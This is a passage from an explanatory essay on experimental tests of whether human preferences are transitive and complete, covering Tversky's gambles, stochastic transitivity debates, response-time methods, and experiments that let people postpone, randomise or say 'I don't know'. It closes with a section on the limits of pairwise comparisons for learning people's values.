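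People with incomplete preferences can also get a perfect score. If the shopper makes every choice by the first function, perhaps out of habit, her choices satisfy GARP and don't reveal the second. Detecting indecision requires experiments that let people postpone a choice or randomise between options.

A refusal to trade one value for another is equally hard to detect, because an experiment with a limited range of trade-offs can't distinguish it from giving one value a heavy weight. In the war experiment, 367 subjects gave the same extreme answer in every scenario. Someone who would never kill a civilian to save any number of soldiers passes the test perfectly, but so does someone who values one civilian as much as ten soldiers, because no scenario offered more than seven soldiers per civilian.

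The experiments also make trading unusually easy. Tokens and millions of lives come in countable units, and the instructions tell people the exchange rate. Someone comparing two careers has to work out what she would be giving up. Even with ordinary goods, choosing consistently seems to get harder as the number of goods grows. Andreoni and Miller mention an experiment by Mattei with eight goods and twenty budgets, in which 30% to 50% of subjects violated GARP. Some of these violations may be due to the larger number of budgets, which gave people more chances to make a mistake.

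## Repeated choices between pairs: do human preferences run in circles?

When someone contradicts herself in a budget experiment, it is hard to tell whether she made a mistake, changed her mind or has inconsistent preferences. One way to find out is to ask her the same questions many times. Mistakes should mostly average out, while a real cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) should recur. Cycles do recur in some people, but researchers disagree about how many, and about whether circular choices imply circular preferences.

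### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce preference cycles using five gambles, each of which paid a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

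Each gamble came on a card that gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so gambles with neighbouring chances looked almost the same. Tversky expected some people to take the better chance when the chances differed a lot, but to ignore the chances and take the bigger prize when they differed only a little. This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder.

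Suppose someone ignores differences of up to 2/24 in the chance of winning. She takes a over b for the extra 25 cents, and for the same reason takes b over c, c over d and d over e. But e's chance is 4/24 higher than a's, so she takes e over a. A utility function would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(d) > u(e) > u(a), which is impossible.

Tversky screened eighteen Harvard students and invited back the eight whose choices leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. One student took a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but took e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, all in the predicted direction. Another student described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterwards. When asked whether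 it might lead to intransitive choices, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

The cycles depended on small steps between the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with these gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the steps in the chance of winning. He also found cycles in choices between college applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility, so the effect isn't limited to gambling.

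A semiorder throws information away, but Tversky showed that cycles don't require this. A person can judge each option as a whole and then compare the totals, which always gives transitive preferences. Or she can compare the options one attribute at a time and add up the advantages. In that case, x ≽ y when

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) ≥ 0,

where uᵢ(x) is how good x is on attribute i, and φᵢ turns a difference on that attribute into an advantage or disadvantage. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, these preferences are transitive only if every φᵢ is linear, so that a difference twice as large always counts exactly twice as much. With two attributes, φ₁ and φ₂ can be curved, but they must have the same shape apart from a change of units.

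His example of how people break this condition is a man buying a car for $2,089. The man adds power steering for $78, which seems negligible next to the price of the car, and then a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 for the same reason. Once he has added other extras too, the car costs $2,593, and he realises he would rather have the basic one than pay $504 for all the extras.

This is a serious problem for the utility model, because comparing one attribute at a time is a natural way to deal with conflicting values. Comparing two salaries is easier than comparing a salary with an amount of free time. But unless the person weighs the differences in a specific way, no utility function describes her choices.

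### Circular choices without circular preferences

Tversky's students didn't give the same answer every time, so he tested weak stochastic transitivity. This rule requires that if a person has at least a 50% chance of choosing x over y, and at least a 50% chance of choosing y over z, they also have at least a 50% chance of choosing x over z.

A person can break this rule without ever having a circular preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a doctoral student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places. She always picks the nearer one, but she teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking of the places changes. She picks the alumni centre over the business library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

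| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

On any given day her ranking is perfectly transitive. The cycle appears only when Jim adds up her choices across days.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore prefer a mixture model, in which a person may have a different ranking each time she chooses, as long as each one is transitive. Every such mixture satisfies the triangle inequality:

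P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose someone ranks x above y 90% of the time and y above z 90% of the time. Both rankings must hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, she also ranks x above z. If she chooses x over z only 70% of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain her choices, and the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. She still satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, because all three figures are above half. For Jim's adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just allowed.

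Most of the evidence for cycles disappears when the triangle inequality is the test. Six of Tversky's eight students violated it, but only one violation was larger than chance could easily explain. (Iverson and Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that, with the correct statistics, only one of the eight significantly violated even weak stochastic transitivity.) Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed more than 20 other studies. In 107 sets of choices pooled across groups of people, they found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

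They then ran their own experiment with 18 students, without screening anyone out. Each student chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets: Tversky's gambles with the prizes adjusted for inflation, gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for prizes such as coffee or film rentals. Only one student significantly violated the triangle inequality, and did so in both sets with cash prizes.

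The pooled data are weaker evidence than their quantity suggests. A group's choices can satisfy the triangle inequality even if some members have cyclic preferences, and they can look irregular even if every member's preferences are consistent. In a snack experiment described in Si (2026), *Is Complexity the Problem?*, subjects chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the last figure to be at least as high as the larger of the other two. A group of people with fixed rankings would produce exactly these figures if 39% of them liked fruit snacks best and most of the rest liked them least, so the violation need not mean that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare.

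In this experiment and in another on how similar images look, Si found that differences between people explained the irregularities better than difficulty in comparing options did. Researchers therefore need many choices from the same person to find out whether that person has cyclic preferences.

### Birnbaum's criticism and error model

Even with a single person, the triangle inequality can miss cycles. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, imagines an experiment with 100 blocks, each of which includes every pair of three options once. In 66 blocks, a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other 34, she makes the opposite choices. Every block contains a cycle, yet the sum is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which is below the limit of 1, so she passes. Someone who alternates between three transitive rankings, like Jim's adviser, can produce almost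 the same percentages. To tell these two people apart, a researcher has to look at which choices occur together within a block.

In Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, a person's preferences may or may not be transitive, but they stay the same throughout a block, and she sometimes makes mistakes when choosing. The experimenter estimates the error rate by presenting the same pair twice in a block. If the chance of a mistake is e, and mistakes are independent, the person will contradict herself with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%.

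Errors in 10% of choices produce a fair number of cycles by themselves. Suppose a person truly ranks A over B over C. If she chooses A over B and B over C but mistakenly picks C over A, her choices form a cycle. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. A researcher should count her as intransitive only if cycles occur more often than her error rate would predict.

With this method, true cycles look rare. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, gave 327 people versions of Tversky's gambles with prizes 100 times larger. They estimated that about 1% were truly intransitive on a set of three gambles. Of the 183 people who changed their choice on at most one of ten repeated pairs, 77% shared one transitive ranking and another 9% had the reverse ranking.

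Birnbaum also disputes the assumption that each choice is an independent draw from a mixture of preferences. In the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, 15 of the 18 students gave more similar answers in blocks that were close together than in blocks that were far apart. This suggests that preferences drift slowly, as they might if someone became more cautious over the session. One student, whose choices satisfied the triangle inequality, still chose in a four-gamble cycle in 12 of 20 blocks. Birnbaum calculates that this would be significant if those had been the only gambles, but because there were five possible sets of four, the cycle "may or may not be real".

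Birnbaum and Regenwetter disagree about how to test for cycles, but in 2011 both thought the evidence for them was weak. Birnbaum is also sceptical of the semiorder as an explanation for the cycles that do occur. Suppose one gamble pays $4.25 with some probability and $3.25 otherwise, while another pays $7.25 with the same probability and $1.25 otherwise. Someone who compares one attribute at a time would find no difference in the probabilities, so changing both equally shouldn't affect her choice. But 95% of people preferred the safer gamble when the chance of the higher prize was 5%, and only 7% did when that chance was 95%. In three further tests, Birnbaum (2010) found few individuals whose choices fitted any model in the semiorder family.

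These results rule out the semiorder as a general account of how people choose between gambles. Some people may still use it for Tversky's gambles, where a disc shows the chance of winning, making small differences hard to see, and the prize is printed on the card. Birnbaum suggests that people may weigh chance and prize together as usual but see two nearly equal discs as identical, which would also produce cycles.

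### Separating preference from noise with response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, tried to settle the dispute by considering how long people took to choose as well as what they chose. People are usually slower and make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so slow choices are more likely to be errors. A cycle of fast choices is harder to dismiss as noise.

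The method starts from a number v(x, y) for how strongly a person prefers x to y, which is negative if she prefers y. In the utility model, v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), so the strengths round any cycle add up to zero:

(u(x) − u(y)) + (u(y) − u(z)) + (u(z) − u(x)) = 0.

For a utility maximiser who compares options A and B, v is the utility of A minus the utility of B, so it is positive when they prefer A. Someone whose preferences run in a circle prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so v would have to be positive for all three pairs. But the three differences in utility add up to zero, so they can't all be positive, and a utility maximiser can't have a cycle. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues don't require v to be a difference in utility and let it take any value for any pair, which allows cycles.

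On each occasion, the strength she feels, S, equals v(x, y) plus noise that averages zero. She chooses x if S is positive and y if it is negative. The further S is from zero, the faster she chooses.

The researcher sees only choices and times, and needs to work out whether the average of S is positive. A majority of choices isn't enough. If a person felt a strength of +1 on 12 occasions and −5 on the other eight, she would choose x 12 times out of 20, but the average would be −1.4. The theorem gives a sufficient condition: she prefers x if, for every deadline t, at least as many x choices as y choices came before t, with strictly more before some deadline. In symbols,

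P(x, y) · G(t) ≥ P(y, x) · H(t) at every deadline t,

where G(t) is the share of her x choices that took no longer than t, and H(t) is the same share for her y choices.

Suppose she chose x 12 times and y eight times. She made seven of those choices within one second, five for x and two for y, and 15 within two seconds, nine for x and six for y. If x also leads at every other deadline, the method identifies a preference for x. If she had instead chosen y five times and x twice within one second, the method would identify no preference, even though she chose x more often overall.

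The reason this works is that the average of S can be written as

∫₀^∞ [Prob(S > s) − Prob(S < −s)] ds.

Stronger preferences produce faster choices, so choosing x before a given deadline means that S was above some level s, and choosing y before it means that S was below −s. If x is chosen at least as often as y before every deadline, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average of S isn't negative either. This holds for any distribution of the noise, symmetric or not.

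If the condition identifies a preference for x over y, y over z and z over x, no utility function can produce the average strengths of preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this a revealed transitivity violation.

### Small exchanges that people reverse in one large one

They applied the method to two existing experiments designed to test transitivity with single-prize gambles. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro had 60 people make 960 choices each over four sessions, with 20 pairs of gambles shown 12 times in each of four conditions. Kalenscher and colleagues had 30 people make 200 choices each in a brain scanner, with ten pairs shown 20 times.

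| Average per person | Four-session experiment | Scanner experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles that violated weak stochastic transitivity | 20.77% | 15.42% |
| Pairs with an identified preference | 56.67% | 77.00% |
| Possible cycles with every preference identified | 20.82% | 54.25% |
| Share of those that were intransitive | 19.24% | 13.83% |

The bottom row gives the main result, but its percentages apply only to cycles in which the method identified every preference. Multiplying the averages suggests that confirmed violations make up roughly 4% of all possible cycles in the four-session experiment and 7% in the scanner experiment. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reasonably call their figures a lower bound, since some unconfirmed cycles may also be real. In the scanner experiment, the individual shares behind the 13.83% ranged from zero to 50% across participants.

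The commonest cycles often involved several small exchanges that people then reversed in one large one. One such cycle in the scanner experiment used these gambles, with prizes in experimental dollars:

- y₁: $500 with a 29% chance
- y₂: $475 with a 32% chance
- y₃: $450 with a 35% chance
- y₄: $425 with a 38% chance

People preferred y₃ to y₄, y₂ to y₃ and y₁ to y₂, each time accepting a chance 3 points lower for another $25. But they also preferred y₄ to y₁, giving up the whole $75 to get the 9 points back. Tversky had predicted this pattern, which resembles the car buyer's.

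In the four-session experiment, the most common cycle ran the other way. People twice gave up $1.27 for an extra 1/24 chance of winning, then gave up a 2/24 chance to get $2.54 back. Someone who ignores small differences in money might do this, but someone who ignores small differences in chance wouldn't. Tversky's model of adding up advantages allows cycles in either direction, but it fits other cycles less well. The ten most common cycles in this experiment include two that go round the same four gambles in opposite directions, and no single rule about small and large steps can explain both.

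Researchers using other methods have also found some intransitive people in recent data. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter found in 2015 that models allowing intransitivity best described seven of the 30 people in the scanner experiment, according to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues. Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, fitted a simplified version of Tversky's model to the same data, and it described 14 of the 30 well. Birnbaum's own error model, applied in 2023 to an experiment with gambles designed to produce cycles, indicated that seven of 22 people had intransitive preferences at least part of the time. These estimates are much higher than the 1% from 2007, but the studies used different gambles and different criteria for counting someone as intransitive.

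### Does this rule out every transitive model?

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the violations of transitivity they found, even if preferences change from one choice to the next. Their theorem supports a narrower claim because it relies on assumptions about noise and response times.

One assumption is that the possible values of S form an unbroken range. A plain mixture of three rankings violates this assumption. Suppose Jim's adviser gives the nearest place a utility of 2, the next 1 and the farthest 0. When she compares the alumni centre with the library, S is +1 on Monday and Friday and −2 on Wednesday, but never anything in between. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge this and add some noise to fill the gaps.

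This restriction does not matter much. The average of S for the adviser is (1 − 2 + 1)/3 = 0, as it is for the other two pairs. More generally, if a person switches between any number of utility functions, her average strengths add up to zero round every cycle, with or without gaps. This would also be visible in the response times. The adviser chooses the library only on Wednesday, but her preference is strongest then, so those choices are the fastest. The library is therefore ahead at early deadlines, and the method correctly finds no preference for the alumni centre.

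The assumption about speed matters much more. Suppose the adviser knows the campus by heart and answers equally quickly every day. At every deadline, she now chooses the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, and the other two pairs show the same split. The method would report a cycle, although she has had a transitive ranking all along. The method could also give a wrong result if someone often presses the left-hand button quickly out of habit, because it counts those presses as signs of a strong preference.

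There is good evidence that the assumption holds on average. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), people took longest to respond when the model predicted they would be indifferent. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that people who repeatedly judged controversial moral scenarios took longer when they departed from their usual answer. The method gives correct results if people choose as in the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option. It also seems to measure something useful about preferences, since Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023) found that it predicted new choices between gambles better than standard utility estimates. Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, likewise reports that response times improved predictions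 of choices between earlier and later payments.

But the theorem requires more than an average tendency. For each pair, response time must depend only on how strongly the person feels at that moment, and the rule linking the two must stay the same across occasions. If she is in a hurry on days when she has one ranking and relaxed on days when she has another, the method can give the wrong result.

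Small samples are a further problem. The theorem is about exact probabilities, but the researchers had only 20 choices per pair from each person in the scanner experiment. They smoothed the response times and checked whether one option stayed ahead, but didn't test how often this would happen by chance. If someone tossed a fair coin for all 20 choices, one option would be ahead or level throughout about 35% of the time, though smoothing would change the figure somewhat. If three such pairs formed a possible cycle, the apparent preferences would be intransitive a quarter of the time, falling to an eighth for cycles of four and a sixteenth for cycles of five. The overall shares of 19.24% and 13.83% are therefore not high enough on their own to rule out chance.

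However, chance doesn't explain why so many people had the same cycle in the same direction. For the cycle from y₁ to y₄, the method identified all four preferences in 18 people, and 12 of them had the intransitive pattern described above. If each preference were random, about one person in 16 would show that pattern. Regular patterns like this are better evidence for real cycles than the overall percentages. They occur among options that differ by small steps on two attributes, which is where Tversky first looked for them.

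## Experiments that let people postpone or randomise

Most of the experiments described so far made people pick an option every time, even when they couldn't rank the options, so their indecision went unrecorded.

Forced choices by a large population can sometimes reveal more. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility for each person, so some pairs can go unranked. They show that researchers can then use an instrumental variable, roughly a factor unrelated to people's utilities, to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. If everyone ranked every option, this factor shouldn't affect their choices, so if it does, some people left options unranked. The test doesn't identify which people were undecided.

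To find indecision in individuals, researchers have run experiments that let people postpone a choice, leave it to chance, or say that they can't rank the options. But people with complete preferences can also have reasons to do each of these things, and much of the work has gone into ruling those reasons out.

### Postponing a choice

Tversky and his fellow psychologist Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that difficult trade-offs can lead people to postpone a choice or make none. They and Itamar Simonson later illustrated this with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia. He found two attractive ones, had trouble choosing between them and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there.

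Someone who maximises a fixed utility function wouldn't do this. If he prefers each encyclopedia to going home with nothing, he still does when both are on the shelf. However, Schelling may have learned something from seeing the second encyclopedia, for example that encyclopedias differ more than he had thought and that he should read some reviews first. In that case he was postponing the purchase to learn more, which a utility maximiser might well do.

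Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, studied postponement with real goods. They used five headsets with similar prices but different strengths, such as a well-known brand or a wireless connection, and showed people all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu. The other group could click "I'm not choosing now" instead. At the end, each person made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one person in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had postponed paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Winners who switched from a headset they had chosen earlier paid £4 or £6.

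About a third of the people who were free to postpone did so at least once, and that third postponed at nearly half the menus. Of all the people free to postpone, 71% never contradicted themselves when they did choose, compared with 57% of the people who had to choose every time.

Most of this difference may be an artefact, because people who choose less often have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Eight people postponed at all or nearly all of the menus, so they were almost certain to be consistent. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who chose at random from the same menus that each real person had chosen from. About 10% of the simulated people were perfectly consistent in the group that could postpone, and practically none in the other group. Subtracting these shares from the real ones leaves 61% and 57%, so the gap shrinks from 14 percentage points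 to 4. Even the original gap was statistically significant only when they pooled the two experiments, and a third experiment, which used lotteries, found no overall difference.

A personality questionnaire provides somewhat better evidence that forcing people to choose makes them inconsistent. Among the third of people who rated themselves most indecisive, 78% were consistent when they could postpone but only 47% when they couldn't. For the most decisive third, the figures were 72% and 70%. People who postponed tended to have higher indecisiveness scores, so making fewer choices probably explains part of the difference among indecisive people too.

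Some individuals' choices look very much like incomplete preferences. One person chose headset V over W and Y, and Z over W and Y, but postponed when V and Z were both available. Someone who chose only when one option was better than all the others would do the same. For 81% of the people who postponed, that rule fitted better than utility maximisation did, though it fitted only 30% of them perfectly. The comparison is a bit unfair to utility maximisation, which in this setting predicts that nobody ever postpones.

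People might also have postponed to get more information. In the first experiment, they could try on the headsets before their final choice, so paying £1 to postpone gave them useful information. The second experiment removed this opportunity, and people postponed about as often as before. This suggests that information wasn't their main reason, but the second experiment also halved the fee for postponing and raised the fee for changing one's mind, which could also have affected how often people postponed.

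Those fees create another reason to postpone. In the second experiment, someone who saw more than a one-in-twelve chance of later wanting to pay £6 to switch would save money on average by paying 50p to postpone. She could have a complete ranking today but think it might change. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) raise this objection to postponement experiments in general. Because people choose at two different times, they may postpone because their preferences are unstable, they like to keep their options open, or they want to think more. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that postponement alone can't identify incomplete preferences. They also found that people who had to choose every time became more consistent as they went along, which suggests that some of them were working out what they preferred. In Sen's terms, their preferences may have been only tentatively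 incomplete.

An earlier experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) resembles the small-improvement test. People could commit to a slightly improved lottery or a slightly larger sum of cash, or wait a week and then choose between the unimproved versions. Anyone who waited gave up an improvement on whichever option they eventually took. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, report that people did postpone at a small cost, but point out that this reveals indecision only if we assume that people with incomplete preferences value flexibility. Someone who expects to know more in a week also has a reason to wait.

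### Leaving the choice to chance

Letting people randomise avoids the problem of two different times, because they can toss a coin immediately. A coin toss between two options is never worth more than the better option to someone who maximises expected utility. If she is indifferent between the options, she would accept a coin toss but wouldn't pay for one.

In a 2017 study, Agranov and Ortoleva gave people the same choice between lotteries several times. People often chose differently from one time to the next and were often willing to pay a small amount to have the choice made at random. According to Halevy and colleagues, choices varied more often when the lotteries were hard to compare. Some of the variation in repeated choices that researchers treat as error may therefore be deliberate.

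However, deliberate randomisation doesn't show that someone's preferences are incomplete. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and you win a prize if you guess the colour of the next ball. If you bet on red, your chance of winning could be anything, but if you toss a coin to choose the colour, it is exactly 50% whatever the urn contains. Someone who dislikes unknown odds would prefer the coin toss as a hedge, and she could still have a complete ranking of the toss and the two bets. In similar theories about lotteries with known odds, people have complete preferences that violate independence, so they can rank a mixture above both of its parts.

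In Cettolin and Riedl's experiment, people chose which of two urns to draw from and won €15 if they drew their chosen colour. One urn had an unknown mix of red and black balls. The other had a known mix, which changed in steps of five balls over 21 choices. In each choice people could also take a middle option, which let chance decide between the urns. Someone who treats the unknown urn as equivalent to one particular known mix has a reason to take the middle option at most once, when the known urn has exactly that mix. But someone who thinks only that her chance with the unknown urn is between 33% and 47% may be unable to rank it against known chances of 35%, 40% and 45%.

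Of the 35 people in the main analysis, 48% took the middle option at least twice. Cettolin and Riedl excluded another 20 who had made plainly bad choices, such as turning down a certain win, but report similar results with them included. When a separate group chose between the known urn and a certain €7.50, only 10% took the middle option at least twice, so people weren't just choosing it whenever two options were close in value. In a third group, where the prize for the unknown urn was €20, people took the middle option at higher known chances of winning, as expected if they were weighing a range of possible odds against a larger prize.

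Hedging was still a possible explanation, so Cettolin and Riedl later ran another experiment to test for it. Someone who hedges prefers the random option to either urn and should be willing to pay a little for it, while someone who can't rank the urns doesn't have this reason to pay. In the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), they again found that about half of participants randomised in a way that was hard to reconcile with standard models of complete preferences. Of these, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both descriptions. Incomplete preferences are therefore the best explanation for roughly a quarter of all participants.

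Even that figure depends on the size of the fee. If hedging is worth less to someone than the fee, she won't pay, and the test will misclassify her as undecided. The test can also mistake an undecided person for someone who is hedging, because she might pay to avoid having to justify a choice.

### Saying "I don't know"

The most direct approach is to ask people whether they can rank two options, but it is hard to give them a reason to answer carefully. If the experimenter tosses a coin whenever someone says "I don't know", people who like coin tosses will say it even when they can rank the options.

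Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, avoided this by not basing anyone's pay on a single answer. Their 639 participants compared gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. For each pair, people could rank one gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know". An algorithm used the rankings to estimate each person's preferences. The experimenters then paid each person with a gamble that the algorithm predicted they would prefer in a new choice. The algorithm ignored the "I don't know" answers, so people had a reason to rank the pairs they were sure about and answer "I don't know" to the rest.

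Only 39% of people ever said "I don't know", and they did so in about 7% of their comparisons, or about 3% of comparisons across everyone. People seem to have understood the difference between this answer and indifference. When a gamble appeared next to an identical copy of itself, 93% ranked the two the same, and less than 1% said they didn't know. The pairs people couldn't rank also differed more in their payoffs than the pairs they ranked the same, which fits the idea that unlike things are harder to compare.

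People who said "I don't know" might have been unsure about the odds or about how much risk they wanted to take. The second is a conflict between values, because it involves weighing safety against a larger prize. Among people who said they were sure of the odds, 36% still said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When the experimenters told new participants the exact probability of each outcome, 37% said it at least once. So uncertainty about the odds can't be the main explanation, and uncertainty about how much risk to take probably is.

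Nielsen and Rigotti also looked for indirect signs of incompleteness. Each person repeated the comparisons in a version that allowed only two answers, and 95% reversed at least one strict preference they had reported. Adding the people who said "I don't know" brings the total to 98%. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these people had incomplete preferences without realising it.

The 98% figure is weak evidence for this. People reported about 45 strict preferences each, so someone with a 7% chance of accidentally reversing each one would have a 96% chance of reversing at least one. The actual reversal rate was 14%, so nearly everyone would have had at least one even if all the reversals were mistakes. The more interesting finding is that people tended to reverse their answers on the same questions where others said "I don't know". This isn't conclusive, because hard questions would also produce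 more mistakes.

The direct measure has problems too. Halevy and colleagues note that people who preferred a coin toss to either gamble had no way to tell the algorithm. People may also say "I don't know" because they lack information. In a separate test, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs, and 36% of people said they couldn't rank a gamble paying $14 or an unknown amount x against one paying $14 or a different unknown amount y. These people probably lacked information rather than being torn between values. In the main experiment people knew all the payoffs, which makes the 39% more informative. Some may also have used a rule of thumb to rank pairs they couldn't compare, in which case the true share would be higher.

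### Ruling out hedging

Halevy and colleagues designed an experiment in which someone with complete preferences could not show certain patterns of randomising, even if she liked to hedge. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on which of two shapes was larger, and they answered three questions. The first two asked them to value the bet on each shape by comparing it with lotteries that had a known chance of winning. They could give a single number or a range. If a student answered "45% to 55%" for the left shape, she would get the lottery if its chance of winning was above 55%, the bet if it was below 45%, and one or the other at random if it was in between. The third question asked students to choose one of the two bets or mix them in any proportion.

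Suppose she gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets, and consider a lottery with a 54% chance of winning. Because 54% is within both ranges, she has chosen a coin toss between the lottery and the left bet over the lottery itself, and has done the same with the right bet. If her preferences are complete, she must like each of these coin tosses at least as much as the lottery. Someone who likes to hedge must then also like an even mixture of the two coin tosses at least as much as the lottery. In this mixture, she gets the lottery half the time and one of the two bets, picked at random, the other half. One of the bets must win, so a randomly picked bet has a 50% chance. Her overall chance is therefore

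½ × 54% + ½ × 50% = 52%.

This is worse than 54%, and nobody prefers a smaller chance of the same prize. So complete preferences can't explain her answers, with or without hedging. Incomplete preferences can explain them, because she may choose a coin toss over a lottery without liking the toss at least as much as the lottery.

The third question can also produce contradictions, and these were more common. For example, someone might say that the right-hand bet is at least as good as a 60% chance of winning but then choose an even mix of the two bets, which wins only 50% of the time. She could have incomplete preferences and settle the same uncertainty differently in different questions, or she could have made a mistake.

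Students mixed the two bets in 63% of rounds. Of these rounds, 32% fitted indifference, because the student had valued both bets at exactly 50%. Another 38% fitted complete preferences with hedging. The remaining 30% fitted neither, which Halevy and colleagues interpret as a sign of incomplete preferences. They consider this a lower bound, since an undecided person can easily give answers that fit a complete ranking. But some of the 30% are probably errors, since in about 4% of the rounds with mixing, students gave single numbers for both bets and their answers still fitted none of the models.

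Careless answering doesn't seem to explain most of the contradictions. Students who did well on a quiz about the rules contradicted complete preferences nearly as often as everyone else, and students typically spent longer on rounds with contradictory answers.

Students' answers also depended on the shapes they compared. One round used two squares, and another used two rectangles with almost the same areas as the squares. Students found these about equally hard, picking the larger square 58% of the time and the larger rectangle 55% of the time. But they valued both bets at 50% in half of the rounds with squares and only 18% of those with rectangles. They gave at least one range in 32% of the rounds with squares and 54% of those with rectangles. Squares can be compared by their sides alone, while rectangles differ in both width and height. Having to combine two dimensions seems to make students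 unable to rank options that they would otherwise consider equal.

Comparing the shapes resembles comparing two jobs by pay and free time, except that the shapes have a correct answer and the jobs may not. Everyone in the experiment wanted to bet on the larger shape and was unsure only which shape that was, so the experiment isolates vague beliefs and doesn't test for conflicting tastes. It would be hard to adapt to tastes, because the argument depends on exactly one of the two bets winning, which gives an even mixture a known 50% chance of winning. A coin toss between jobs A and B has no such known value. Nielsen and Rigotti's results are more relevant to conflicting tastes, although their method is less rigorous.

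### Learning people's values from forced comparisons

Forced comparisons are also a standard way to teach AI systems what people value. Language model developers, for example, often show people two responses and ask which is better. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study what developers lose by relying on such comparisons if each person has several priorities that can conflict. They consider rules for making decisions on people's behalf, such as who should get a donated kidney.

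Asking about one decision at a time can mislead the developer even if people always have an answer. Suppose a rule will give out two goods, and someone thinks that her cousin and a stranger should get one each. If the developer asks her about each good separately, her concern for equality doesn't settle either answer, because it depends on who gets the other good. If she also cares very slightly more about her cousin, she will say "my cousin" both times. The developer will conclude that both goods should go to the cousin, which is close to the worst outcome by her own values. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such questions can reveal how much she cares about equality.

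The other problem is indecision. Flanigan and Si reviewed interviews in which 20 people each made three choices about who should get a kidney. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20. One person, choosing between a patient who had a child and would live another 10 years and a patient who had no dependents and would live another 20, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Hedging is a loose criterion, since people also hedge about decisions they are fairly sure of. Also, only eight people showed signs of indecision in more than one choice.

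In Flanigan and Si's model, a person adds up the evidence for each answer separately, weighting each priority by its importance. She is in conflict if there is a lot of evidence overall but the two sides are nearly balanced. For example, she might have 0.5 in favour of one patient and 0.4 in favour of the other. If she needs a difference of at least a quarter of the total, or 0.225, she can't decide, because the difference is only 0.1. If the figures were 0.05 and 0.04, she might feel that the choice hardly mattered. Flanigan and Si call this indifference, although a small improvement to one option might not change her answer, whereas it would break a true tie. The model also leaves fewer pairs unranked than the multi-utility model, in which a single dissenting utility function is enough to prevent a ranking.

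They then simulated people who were sometimes undecided but had to answer anyway, and a learning algorithm that treated every answer as a real preference. The table shows how much worse the resulting decisions were, as a percentage of the difference between the best and worst available options.

| How people settled undecided cases | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| By tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
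| By their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| By choosing whoever was more like them | 2.6% | 39% |

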